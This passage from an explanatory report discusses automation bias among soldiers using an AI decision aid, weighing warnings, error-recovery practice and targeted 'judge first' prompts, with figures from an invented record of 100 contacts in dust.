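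Soldiers may also gain less from these measures than the participants in many experiments did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like their real work. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the judgements they made. If infantry soldiers behave more like the experts, a measure designed to make them doubt the aid may prevent few wrong decisions and lead them to reject a good deal of correct advice. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice even without such a measure.

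Warnings are the riskiest measure in this respect because they are easy to repeat and seldom indicate which advice to doubt. The thirty-crew experiment offers some encouragement, because the crews that heard about the pilot's mistakes ended up trusting it most. They had also practised resending a message when the pilot failed to respond, so they may have learned that they could deal with failures. Trust ratings don't measure reliance, but pairing a warning with practice in recovering from the error seems more promising than repeating the warning.

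Targeting a measure also saves time. If judging first takes ten seconds, doing it for all 100 contacts in the invented record takes nearly 17 minutes. Doing it only for the 20 contacts in dust takes a little over three minutes and covers eight of the ten disagreements in which the aid is wrong. But the targeted prompt depends on someone having already discovered that dust is the problem. It would not appear in smoke or snow, which the record does not cover, so the platoon leader would have to notice for herself that she was using the aid in untested conditions.
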